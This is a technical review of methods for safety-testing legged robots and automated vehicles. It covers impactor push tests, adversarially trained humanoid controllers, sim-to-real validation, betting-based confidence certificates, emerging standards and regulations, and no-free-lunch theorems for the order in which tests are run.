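Physical push tests have traditionally used hands, feet, sticks and yoga balls, so laboratories could not easily repeat each other's work. In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (2023), Weng, Castillo and colleagues used a ram from injury research, in which compressed air drives a 6.4-kilogram impactor in a straight line. The air pressure sets the impactor's speed to within 0.1 m/s.

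Researchers struck the front of Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, 36 times while it walked in place under one of three controllers. They raised the pressure gradually and stopped testing a controller after two falls in a row. An overhead rail held the robot loosely to keep it from crashing to the floor, and the researchers judged from its movements whether it would have fallen.

Weng and colleagues argue that testers should specify the momentum of a blow rather than its force. The force depends on how long the contact lasts, which depends on how the robot moves. The impactor slowed down faster with some controllers than with others, so the same blow produced different forces. Testers who prescribed the force would therefore hit some robots with more momentum than others.

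The controller the researchers judged best withstood a blow with a momentum of 26.4 kg·m/s, about the same as an average straight punch from an Olympic boxer. But the strongest blow a robot survives is an unreliable measure. Agility's own controller fell when the impactor struck at 3.89 m/s but recovered at 4.23 m/s, a blow of about 27.1 kg·m/s, which is more than the best controller's figure. A third controller recovered at 3.214 m/s and fell at 3.216 m/s.

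Weng and colleagues conclude that a harder blow does not necessarily lead to a worse outcome. This is true of individual blows, but the probability of a fall may still rise steadily with momentum. The blows arrived at different points in the robot's step, so a weaker one could hit at a worse moment. Finding out whether the probability rises steadily would take many blows at each speed and each point in the step, far more than 36. Until then, a laboratory can't assume that a robot that has survived one blow is safe against every weaker one.

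### Training humanoids against selective attacks

An adversary that disturbs a robot constantly can make its controller too cautious. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, therefore made their adversary pay for each attack. At every step, it decides whether to interfere at all, and it maximises

Σ Rₜ − λ Σ bₜ,

where Rₜ rewards falls and instability, and bₜ is 1 if it attacks and 0 if it waits. The adversary can alter sensor readings, the terrain map, motor commands and joint torques. In one simulated run, it left the robot alone on flat ground and attacked only as the robot began to climb stairs.

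Training alternated between the adversary and the controller for a Unitree G1 humanoid. Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 produced a better controller because the attacks became more selective, but raising it to 10 left too few attacks to learn from.

In simulation, a controller trained with random disturbances succeeded in 94.4% of runs under random disturbances and in none under attack. An adversarially trained controller succeeded in 97.4% of runs under random disturbances and 95.7% under attack. Training may have adapted this controller to one particular adversary, so the 95.7% figure is hard to interpret without results against a new one.

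The tests on a real G1 avoid this problem, because no adversary chose the terrain. Each controller attempted each surface 20 times.

| Surface | Trained with random disturbances | Trained with selective attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 30° slopes | 55% | 90% |
| 16 cm stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Across all five surfaces, failures fell from 36 in 100 attempts to 10 in 100. With 20 attempts per surface, chance would not usually produce gains as large as those on slopes and stairs. The smaller gains on gravel, sand and grass could each be due to chance, although the improved controller did better on all three. Its failures were still frequent enough to find easily.

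### Does searching beat random testing here?

Random testing often does well when failures are fairly common. *Not an Accident* (2026) compared directed and random searches for collisions by humanoid robots in 35 scenarios. The directed search found 3,277 failures and the random search found 1,760. Both found at least one in every scenario, so either would have been enough for an engineer who needed only one example per scenario.

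Physical tests are expensive, so other recent methods look for varied failures. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) tested how well a four-legged robot followed speed commands in 30 tests, the first ten of them random. The method found more varied failures than random sampling or an earlier search method, which concentrated on runs that barely counted as failures, but the comparison used only two repeats. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) similarly searches for many different terrains on which a controller fails.

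### Standards that are still drafts

ASTM International, a major standards body, does not yet have a standard push test that manufacturers can use to certify a legged robot's balance. In September 2025, its subcommittee on legged robots, F45.06, chaired by Bowen Weng of the impactor study, had no active standards and one proposal, *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (ASTM, June 2023). The proposal's public record showed no ballot by February 2026.

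The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is further along with ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. According to the proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, existing standards do not fully cover these robots. The standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not apply to industry.

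ISO 25785-1 was a working draft in June 2025 and a committee draft out for consultation a year later. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid in a home or shop. Its scope covers hazards, but listing hazards does not establish how often each one occurs, so even the finished standard may not give testers the p they need to calculate a fall rate.

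China is planning standards on a larger scale. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), the industry ministry's draft plan sets a target date of 2028 and includes methods for testing capabilities. Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that in December 2026 the ministry invited comments on proposals for nine mandatory humanoid standards, two of which concern mechanical and electrical safety. The ministry is still deciding whether to start these projects, so they don't yet provide a test that laboratories could run.

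### Why cutting the power is not a safe stop

Cutting the power with an emergency stop makes most factory machines safe, but it makes a humanoid in mid-step fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap". The robot's safe state is standing still, which it can maintain only while its sensors, motors and balance controller keep working.

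The researchers, from Siemens, set up a 3 by 1.5 metre work cell for a Unitree G1. If a person crosses a light curtain, a safety computer sends the robot a wireless command to stop and stay balanced. Engineers can use established methods to calculate the failure rates of the light curtain and safety computer. They can do the same for the switches that cut the power in an ordinary machine. In Siemens's reference design, those switches fail dangerously about 1.45 times per billion hours. Nobody has established a failure rate for the robot's balance controller.

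Stopping too abruptly can cause a fall. If a stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to complete the step before it can stand still. Ding and colleagues measured stopping times of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds and calculated a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds from the moment a person crosses the light curtain.

That total allows 39 milliseconds for the wireless link. The system can wait up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as lost, which raises the worst case to about 1.3 seconds. A person walking at the standard speed of 1.6 m/s would cover about two metres in that time, which is more than the width of the cell, and the robot might also be walking towards them.

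Ding and colleagues cut the wireless connection 12 times, and the robot came to a balanced stop within 1.3 seconds each time. By the zero-failure formula, 12 successes rule out only failure rates above about 22% per stop. An adversarial test could get more from a few trials by searching for the point in the robot's step when a stop command is most likely to make it fall.

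## Do failures found in simulation also occur on the real machine?

Some do, but a simulator can also produce failures that the real machine would not have and miss failures that it would have. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated seven simulated scenarios on a test track. The real car broke the safety rule in five of eight runs of the scenarios that had failed in simulation, and in one of 15 runs of the scenarios that had passed.

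### Why this affects efficiency

A search that finds a crash within 30 simulated runs helps an engineer only if the crash points to a fault in the car. Suppose the car would really crash in one scenario in 10,000, and errors in the simulator add false crashes in one scenario in 1,000. If a search finds both kinds equally easily, 10 of every 11 crashes it returns are false. Making the search a hundred times faster doesn't change that share, so the engineer must still examine an average of 11 crashes to find a real one.

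The share of simulated crashes that would also happen on the real car falls as the car improves. If developers cut the real crash rate to one in a million and the simulator stays the same, that share is only about one in 1,000.

A search may also favour crashes that happen only in the simulator. Most of the recordings that developers can use to check a simulator come from ordinary driving, but an adversarial policy is designed to depart from ordinary driving. If the simulated tyres have too little grip in a violent swerve, a policy rewarded for crashes will learn to provoke violent swerves.

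Importance weights can't correct for crashes that happen only in simulation. In the first example, the weighted crash rate would settle at 11 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and more runs would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong rate.

### From the simulator to the track

Fremont and colleagues built a detailed virtual copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In their scenario, a car running Apollo 3.5 turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates, and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. The safety rule required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart, and the car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre.

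One team simulated 1,294 random combinations, and about 2% broke the rule. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people needed about four hours to set up the equipment and another four to complete around 25 runs, so the team could try only a few scenarios.

| Result in simulation | Scenarios | Track runs | Track runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
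| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, but similar scenarios failed | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, as did similar scenarios | 2 | 5 | 0 |

One of the five recurring failures was a collision with the dummy. If the simulator's results were unrelated to those on the track, the chance of at least five of the six violations falling in those eight runs would be less than 1%. The recurrence rate of 62.5% is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval would be 24% to 91% even if all eight runs were independent, and they repeated only two scenarios.

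Scenarios that passed in simulation also passed on the track in 14 of 15 runs (93.3%). Simulation could still miss most real violations, because about 98% of the simulated scenarios passed. If one in 15 of those broke the rule on the track, they would account for about five in six of all real violations. The true share is probably lower, since ten of the 15 runs used scenarios chosen for being close to a failure. The other five runs had no violations, but so few runs rule out only failure rates above 45%.

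The one scenario that passed in simulation but led to a violation on the track would have been hard to identify from its simulation score. In simulation, the car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, farther than in one of the two scenarios that the team considered comfortably safe. On the track, it came within 1.94 metres in one of three runs.

Failures found by a guided search may recur on the real machine less often than these results suggest. Fremont and colleagues drew their scenarios at random, so no search algorithm was steering towards the simulator's inaccuracies. They also left a second group of simulated failures out of the track tests. In these, the pedestrian waited a long time before setting off, which the track equipment could not easily reproduce.

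A failure that occurs both in simulation and on the track may also have a different cause in each. Fremont and colleagues used the track recordings to attribute four of the six violations to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In another violation, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the collision, it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. They published no such diagnosis for the simulated failures, so the simulation may have correctly predicted the danger but not its cause. Track tests with virtual vehicles, like the Autoware tests, could not have revealed the detection failure.

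### The same test with different results

Repeating a scenario on the track gave very different distances between the car and the pedestrian dummy. In one scenario, the smallest gap ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. The gap varied partly because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

To remove error caused by differences in the pedestrian's timing, Fremont and colleagues took the actual timing from four track runs and simulated each run five times with identical settings. They compared the car's paths with the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst mismatch between two paths in metres or seconds. The average mismatch was between 5 and 11 for a track run and its simulations, and between 1.1 and 3.7 for repeated simulations of the same run, a fifth to two-thirds as large.

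The simulator was deterministic, so this variation came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. The larger gap between simulation and track had several possible causes. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not capture the effect of a slight uphill slope. The simulated laser scanner also produced fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on different computers in simulation and on the track.

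Random variation is a particular problem for search programs because they keep the runs with the lowest scores, and some of those scores are low by luck. Suppose the car clears the safety limit by an average of two metres over identical runs, and the distance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a metre. About one run in 30,000 will cross the limit. A search that makes 100,000 such runs will return about three failures, and each will almost certainly disappear when the tester runs it again.

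Those three failures are real but very rare if the software in the real car has the same irregular timing, and false if the irregularity exists only in the link to the simulator. Rerunning every reported failure ten times would take little effort and would separate the repeatable ones from the rest before track testing. Fremont and colleagues suggest that scenarios that vary little between runs are more likely to reproduce on the track, while large variation may itself be a sign of oversensitive driving software.

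The same questions apply to learned world models, which are neural networks trained on recordings to predict what happens after the machine takes an action, often as camera images. They can replace hand-built simulators and closely copy the look of real scenes. But recordings contain few crashes or falls, so the network has to extrapolate in the scenarios that an adversarial search targets. A network trained mostly on drivers who braked in time might predict that a car stops in an impossibly short distance. Realistic images are not evidence that the predicted motion is correct. A better check is to give the model the starting state and actions from real near-failures that it was not trained on, then compare its predictions with what happened.

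### Using real tests to correct simulations

A few real tests can sometimes correct the results of many simulated ones. The simplest way is to assume a limit on the simulator's error. If the simulated failure rate is 2% and the tester assumes that the real rate is at most three percentage points higher, the upper bound on the real rate is 5%. Vincent and colleagues use this kind of bound, but Chen and Weng (2026) point out in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* that it is valid only if the assumed limit is correct.

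Testers can also run the same scenarios in simulation and in reality, and use the difference to correct the simulated failure rate. Suppose 2% of 10,000 simulated runs fail. The tester then runs 100 scenarios both ways, and three fail in simulation and five in reality. The difference is two percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 4%. SureSim, a method by Badithela and colleagues, uses paired tests of this kind.

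With so many simulated runs, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the paired simulated and real runs, so the number of real tests saved depends on how well the simulator predicts each real result. In Fremont and colleagues' 23 track runs, simulation and reality disagreed four times. The variance of the differences between simulated and track results is only 14% lower than the variance of the track results. Scaling the correction to match the correlation between simulated and track results would increase the reduction to about 37%. Those runs were not a random sample, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a simulator can help choose scenarios and still save few real tests when measuring a failure rate.

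Pairing can also be impractical, because each time a tester would have to put a walking robot into exactly the same pose in the laboratory as in the simulator.

### Betting on the next real test

Chen and Weng's method produces a confidence interval, which they call a performance certificate, for an average result such as a fall rate. It bets against every possible value of the average, and a value is probably wrong if betting against it makes a large profit. The method needs neither pairs nor an assumed limit on the simulator's error.

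Every test result, y, must be a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. For each candidate average μ, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1. The method then works as follows:

1. Run a set of K simulators and record the mean and variance of the results from each one.
2. Before each real test, combine these into a weighted mean m and a weighted variance v. All simulators start with the same weight.
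3. For each candidate μ, set the stake to λ = κ(m − μ)/[v + (m − μ)²], where κ is a number up to 1 that controls how boldly to bet. Limit the stake so that no result can reduce the wealth to zero.
4. Run one real test and record y.
5. Multiply the wealth for each candidate by 1 + λ(y − μ).
6. Give more weight to the simulators whose mean and variance made y likely.
7. Reject every candidate whose wealth has ever reached 20. The interval spanning the remaining candidates is the 95% certificate. Return to step 2 for the next test.

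If μ is the true average, y − μ averages zero, so no stake chosen in advance can make the wealth grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20. The interval therefore has at least a 95% chance of containing the true average throughout the test, even if every simulator is wrong. The tester can check the interval after each run and stop at any time, unlike with the usual formulas, which assume a fixed number of runs.

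Suppose the simulators predict a fall rate of 10%, so m is 0.1 and v is 0.09. With κ = 1, the stake against the candidate μ = 0.5 is −0.4/0.25, or −1.6. The wealth is multiplied by 1.8 if the robot stays up and by 0.2 if it falls. These factors average 1 if the true fall rate is 50%. If the robot stays up six times in a row with the same forecast each time, the wealth reaches 34 and the tester can reject a fall rate of 50%.

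Better simulators reduce the number of tests needed. If the true fall rate is 10%, the wealth in this example reaches 20 in about eight tests. If the simulators had predicted a fall rate of 30% instead, it would take about 12.

However, even with a perfect simulator, the method needs at least as many tests without a fall as the zero-failure formula does. The wealth must stay positive after a fall, so each clean test can multiply it by at most 1/(1 − μ). Reaching 20 in n clean tests therefore requires (1 − μ)ⁿ to be 0.05 or less, which is the same condition as in the zero-failure formula. Ruling out a fall rate of one in 1,000 still takes at least 2,995 clean tests on the real robot. The method is useful for common failures and for continuous measures such as tracking error, but it can't replace the millions of runs needed for very rare crashes.

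The guarantee also assumes that the real tests are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. For a measure with no natural maximum, such as distance, the tester has to justify an upper limit. The guarantee applies only to the conditions of the real tests, so a set of critical scenarios would not by itself give a failure rate for ordinary use.

Chen and Weng also analyse which simulators to include by comparing the method with an ideal gambler who knows the true mean and variance. Part of the method's loss relative to this gambler depends on how close the best simulator is to the truth. Another part comes from having to find out which simulator is best, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of simulators, K. Going from seven simulators to 756 multiplies this part by about 3.4. A large and varied set is therefore reasonable when the tester knows little about the robot.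 If one simulator is accurate and clearly better than the others, a small set can work just as well.

### Impact tests and other experiments

Chen and Weng tried the method on synthetic data and on three robots, including the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot running its manufacturer's software. A 500-gram steel ball swung like a pendulum from a fixed height and struck the Go2 while it stood still. The robot's feet started in the same places each time, but its body pose varied, so the ball did not always hit the same spot. The procedure follows the draft ASTM push test for legged robots. Chen and Weng measured how far the robot had moved and turned once it was stable again, so the experiment does not give a fall rate.

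The researchers had no simulator of the Go2 for this experiment. They replayed the recorded results and took the forecasts from synthetic probability distributions with many different means and variances. The intervals still became narrower, because the method gave more weight to whichever distributions fitted the early results. This is evidence for the betting procedure, but it does not test whether simulated impacts predict real ones. The same applies to a second replay, which used 48 runs of a wheeled robot arm from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

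The test on a Unitree G1 humanoid did use a physics simulator. Chen and Weng sent the robot joystick commands and measured how accurately it followed them. Three versions of the simulator, which differed in physical properties such as joint damping, did about as well as much larger synthetic sets and narrowed the interval faster in the early tests.

Chen and Weng report how much narrower the intervals were than those of nine other methods, but not how many real tests this saved. Readers can roughly estimate that number from the widths, because an interval's width is usually inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests.

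| Number of real tests | Average reduction in width | Roughly equivalent to multiplying the tests by |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Up to 30 | 32% | 2.2 |
| Up to 50 | 37% | 2.5 |
| All test lengths | 52% | 4.3 |

By this conversion, a laboratory that can run only 30 impacts would get about the precision it would otherwise get from 65. The saving compared with the best of the nine methods would be smaller than this average. The saving also depends on the simulators. With a deliberately biased set, the average reduction was 23%, but it varied by 60 percentage points, so some intervals must have been wider than those of the other methods. An ordinary t-test sometimes gave narrower intervals than the betting method, but they did not reliably contain the true average.

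### What approval bodies require

Regulators accept simulated tests as evidence if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible. In June 2026, a UN vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation.

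The UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The Global Technical Regulation has no direct effect on manufacturers. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each country that signed the underlying agreement is expected to start bringing some or all of the regulation into national law, and must give notice if it decides it cannot.

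The draft rules require manufacturers to combine simulation with track and road tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers must show that all three are credible. The law firm Sidley notes that authorities would judge the simulation evidence themselves and could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. rFpro, which sells simulators, says in its summary *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that manufacturers must document the simulator's limits, assumptions and numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results.

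It is hard to decide how much agreement is enough. In its February comments on the draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported the global rules but objected to the section on simulators. It complained that the section covers even the qualifications of individual staff but sets no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. The carmakers have an interest in lighter rules, but the second complaint is serious, because without a benchmark two authorities could reach opposite decisions about a simulator whose failures recur in five of eight track runs.

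The European Union's approval rules for automated driving also include criteria for assessing simulator results (the text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database). UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance systems, has an annex of principles for judging whether a simulator is credible.

Authorities can also run their own confirmatory tests. In April, the European Commission proposed guidance that would let them do this in simulation, as long as the scenarios are within the simulator's capabilities, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the negotiations. Assessors could change the starting conditions or other details of scenarios the manufacturer has already tested, to check that its evidence is representative. In Fremont and colleagues' study, the only scenario that passed in simulation but failed on the track was close to scenarios that had failed, which suggests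 that such variations are worth testing. But if assessors use the manufacturer's simulator, their tests will share its errors, which only a physical test can reveal.

The guidance was still a draft when negotiators scheduled it for discussion in September (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). A new working group will address the remaining questions, including how to assess whether a system drives as well as a competent and careful human. Its first meeting is due to begin in The Hague on 7 December 2026.

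## Is any order of testing best for every system?

No single order of testing is best for every system, because a scenario that exposes a fault in one may be harmless to another. In their 2022 paper on adversarial testing, Weng and colleagues present a theorem that all orders of testing do equally well on average if every possible system is equally likely. They believe it is the first impossibility theorem for safety testing. Its practical importance depends on how closely real cars and robots fit that assumption, and most are far from it.

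### The theorem

Weng and colleagues compare testing programs that choose from the same starting states and actions but try them in different orders. One program might begin with hard pushes and another with gentle ones, and either may use earlier results to choose its next run. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite. Weng and colleagues consider this realistic because digital equipment records everything with limited precision.
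- A program never repeats a run.
- The tester knows nothing about the system, and so treats every possible rule for how its state changes as equally likely.

Let A and B be two such programs, f a possible system, and g a list of results from m runs. Then

Σ P(g | f, m, A) = Σ P(g | f, m, B),

where both sums run over all possible systems. Averaged over those systems, A and B are equally likely to produce any given list of results. They are therefore equally likely to have found a failure by the tenth run, or by the thousandth.

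Weng and colleagues adapted this from a result about optimisation, the search for the input that gives the lowest or highest value. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. If a method beats random search on some problems, it must do worse on average across the rest. A falsification program is doing optimisation when it looks for the lowest robustness score.

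*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares two methods for finding a low value, one that moves towards lower values and one that moves towards higher values. Averaged over all possible problems, the two methods do equally well. For safety testing, this means that a search heading towards near-crashes would do no better, averaged over every conceivable car, than one heading away from them.

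### Why the order makes no difference

The proof is a counting argument. If there are N scenarios, each with r possible results, there are rᴺ possible systems. Whichever scenario the tester runs first, exactly 1/r of these systems give any particular result. The tester may use that result to choose the second scenario. Among the systems that match the first result, exactly 1/r give any particular result in the second, because each combination of results belongs to exactly one system. After m runs, any given list of results matches r^(N−m) systems, regardless of which scenarios the tester chose.

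Wolpert and Macready prove this theorem by induction on the number of runs. Across all possible systems, the results so far carry no information about the scenarios the tester has not yet run, so a program cannot use them to choose better tests. They also show that the theorem holds for methods that choose the next test at random.

Four scenarios that each end in a pass or a failure have 16 possible patterns of results. Whichever scenario the tester runs first, it fails in half of these patterns. In a quarter of them, the first scenario passes and the second fails, and so on. If all 16 patterns are equally likely, the first failure therefore comes at test k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, in any order. One pattern has no failures.

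Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, checked this case by testing all 24 orders in which to try four points and counting the steps each order took to find the lowest value in each of the 16 patterns. The orders differed on individual patterns, sometimes finding the lowest value at the first step and sometimes at the last, but every order took 30 steps in total.

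### What prior knowledge changes

Now suppose the four scenarios are pushes of increasing strength, and the tester knows that a stronger push is never safer than a weaker one. Then only five of the 16 patterns are possible. The table shows how many tests each order takes to find a failure.

| Weakest push that topples the robot | Tests, strongest push first | Tests, weakest push first |
|---|---|---|
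| Push 1 (the gentlest) | 1 | 1 |
| Push 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Push 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Push 4 (the hardest) | 1 | 4 |
| None | no failure | no failure |

If the five patterns are equally likely, the first test finds a failure in four cases out of five when it uses the strongest push, and in one out of five when it uses the weakest. If the robot survives the strongest push, the tester can conclude that the other three pushes are safe without running them.

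All of this advantage comes from the rule about stronger pushes. Partial confidence in the rule also helps, though not by much. If the tester gives the rule a 10% chance of being true and otherwise considers all 16 patterns equally likely, the strongest push has a 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 53%, chance of finding a failure on the first test, compared with 47% for the weakest push.

The best order also depends on the aim. A tester looking for the weakest push that topples the robot needs 2.8 tests on average when working through the pushes in order from either end, but 2.4 when starting with push 3 and then narrowing the range.

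Wolpert and Macready express this dependence on knowledge as a formula. The probability that a method produces a certain result is

Σ P(f) × P(result | f, method),

where the sum runs over all problems f and P(f) is the probability of meeting each one. A method does well if it gets good results on the problems that have high probability. They add that it isn't enough for the problems to have some pattern. The person choosing the method has to know what the pattern is and use it.

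### Two controllers for one robot

Weng and colleagues illustrate this in simulation with two controllers for Cassie, a two-legged robot. The first was a neural network with a memory of earlier measurements, trained by reinforcement learning. The second, HZDES, combined a mathematical model of walking with an evolutionary search for good settings. Both controllers were supposed to bring the robot to a steady 0.4 m/s from any starting speed between −0.2 and 0.8 m/s.

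In each ten-second run, the simulator alternately pushed the robot's torso for one second and released it for one second. The pushes reached 40 newtons forwards or backwards and 20 newtons to either side. Weng and colleagues mapped which pushes the robot could withstand for each starting speed, and for speeding up, slowing down and walking steadily.

The two maps were very different. The neural network was more vulnerable to pushes from the rear left, especially when the robot was walking slowly or backwards. A tester would find falls sooner with HZDES by starting with pushes that drive the robot backwards. An order that is efficient for one controller therefore wastes runs on the other, even though both run on the same robot body.

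Stronger pushes were not always more dangerous, either. When the neural network was controlling the robot and the robot was slowing down at 0.2 m/s, it stayed up under a sideways push of 20 newtons but fell under one of 10. A tester who assumed that a stronger push is always at least as dangerous would have run only the 20-newton test and wrongly concluded that the robot could withstand the weaker push. The impact tests on the humanoid Digit had a similar result.

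This single reversal is weak evidence about the controller's general behaviour. The mapping program excludes a push after one fall, and details such as the robot's sideways speed varied from run to run. The program's confidence level applies to the map as a whole, so the 20-newton push may have been tested only a few times. Weng and colleagues say that such reversals are still rare in good controllers.

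The experiment shows that the best order can differ between two competent controllers. It doesn't test the theorem, which is about an average over all possible systems. The theorem also doesn't rule out a useful strategy for a tester who doesn't know which of the two controllers the robot is running. The tester could alternate between the two orders, which would take at most twice as many runs to find a first failure as the better order alone.

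### Runs with more than one step

The theorem as Weng and colleagues state it has a problem. They assume that every rule for a single step is equally likely, but a test is a run of many steps. They acknowledge in their proof that the results of whole runs are then not equally likely across all possibilities. They argue that the results are equally likely within a smaller set, but a small example contradicts this.

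Suppose a standing robot is pushed from the left or the right at each step, and a push from a given side either always topples it or always leaves it standing as before. There are four possible robots, all equally likely: one that withstands both pushes, one that falls to both, and two that fall to only one. Each test consists of two pushes. The test "left, left" topples two of the four robots, while "left, right" topples three. A tester who starts with "left, right" is therefore more likely to find a failure in the first test, even though all three assumptions hold.

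The order matters because the second push in "left, left" repeats a step whose result the tester already knows. The run as a whole is new, so the ban on repeated runs doesn't exclude it. The theorem still holds if each test is a single step, or if the tester assumes directly that every pattern of results across whole runs is equally likely. The example favours sequences that try different things, but it gives no reason to start with harder pushes.

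### How far the assumption is from real testing

Weng and colleagues present their third assumption as a formal version of what testers usually mean by a black box. They cite the survey by Corso and colleagues, but its definition is much weaker, requiring only that the system's model be unknown or too complex to reason about. Under that definition, a tester may know nothing about a car's software and still know that the car can't stop instantly.

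Treating all systems as equally likely is also a strong assumption. If each of a million scenarios can end in a pass or a failure, nearly all possible systems fail between 49.8% and 50.2% of them. A machine near release fails far less often. Under the same assumption, the chance of failure in the next new scenario would still be one half after a thousand clean runs, so test results would give no evidence about untested scenarios.

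Wolpert, who proved a similar theorem for machine learning, calls the uniform distribution a tool for proving results about other distributions and does not defend it as a description of the world. His theorem applies to the neural networks that some testers train to predict failures. Averaged over all possible systems, the networks' predictions for untested scenarios are no better than those of any other method, so their success in practice depends on real failures following some pattern.

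Wolpert and Macready's theorem covers any measure of performance that depends only on the results, and not on which scenarios produced them, such as the number of runs before the first failure. It doesn't cover the precision of a failure-rate estimate, which testers also want to know, because that depends on how likely each scenario is under the nominal distribution, p.

Suppose one scenario makes up 70% of ordinary use and three others make up 10% each, and all 16 patterns of passes and failures are equally likely. Before any tests, the tester's uncertainty about the failure rate has a standard deviation of 0.36. Running the common scenario first reduces it to 0.09, while running a rare one first barely changes it. The order therefore matters even though the tester doesn't know which scenarios are dangerous. Weng and colleagues include importance sampling among the methods their theorem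 covers, but the theorem can apply only to how quickly those methods find failures, not to how precisely they estimate a failure rate.

Weng and colleagues say that the successes of adaptive testing and importance sampling on particular systems are not counterexamples to their theorem, because those systems were not black boxes in the sense the theorem requires. If so, the theorem also gives no reason to doubt that the speedups were real.

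They also accept that the theorem does not hold for the vehicles in their own experiments. A car can accelerate only as quickly as its engine allows, cannot move directly sideways, and normally stays still once it has braked to a stop. They suggest that the assumption might hold for some smaller set of driving situations, but do not identify one. They expect the theorem to become more relevant as robots grow more complex. Complexity makes a tester's expectations less reliable, as the 10-newton fall suggests, but even a very complex robot obeys the laws of motion.

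### When the theorem fails

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe a later, sharper theorem for the case in which only some problems are possible, all equally likely. All search methods are then equal if and only if the set of problems is "closed under permutation", meaning that every rearrangement of a pattern of results in the set is also in the set. The five patterns in the push example fail this condition, because they include a robot that falls only to the hardest push but not one that falls only to the gentlest.

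Igel and Toussaint then extended the theorem to problems that are not equally likely. In pass-or-fail testing, their version holds when the probability of a pattern of passes and failures depends only on how many scenarios fail, not on which ones. This answers the objection that real machines don't fail half of their tests. A tester may know that failures are extremely rare, or even their exact number, and still have no reason to prefer one order.

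In that situation, the average number of tests needed to find a failure is

(N + 1)/(n + 1),

where N is the number of scenarios and n is the number that fail. With ten failures among a million scenarios, any order that avoids repeats takes about 91,000 tests on average. Rarity makes testing slow, but it does not by itself make a search better than random testing.

Igel and Toussaint give two reasons to think that practical problems rarely meet the condition. The first is that very few sets of problems are closed under permutation. By their formula, only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets of pass-or-fail patterns for four tests qualify, and the share shrinks extremely fast as the number of tests grows. This argument is weak on its own because, as they point out, real problems are not a random selection of patterns.

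The second reason is more persuasive. In most real problems, the result can change only by a limited amount between neighbouring inputs. Suppose a small change in another driver's braking can alter the smallest gap between two cars by a few metres, but never from the largest possible value to the smallest. Some rearrangements of the scenarios would break this limit by putting very safe ones next to crashes. The set is therefore not closed under permutation, and the theorem does not apply.

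Other researchers have found similar exceptions. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) proves that if neighbouring inputs tend to have similar values, searching around the best results found so far can beat blind search under certain conditions. *The Neighbours' Similar Fitness Property for Local Search* (2020) describes an earlier example in which local search outperformed random testing when Droste and colleagues limited the complexity of the problems. For quantities that vary continuously, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that such theorems hold only in a few extreme cases. Speeds and distances are continuous, although Weng and colleagues can reply that a computer stores them as a finite set of numbers.

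These exceptions remove the guarantee that all orders are equal, but they don't identify the best one. Wolpert stresses that showing that real problems are not uniformly distributed does not establish which method to use. Averaged over all possible distributions of problems, the methods are again equal. Igel and Toussaint likewise say that breaking the condition allows only a "free appetizer", not a free lunch.

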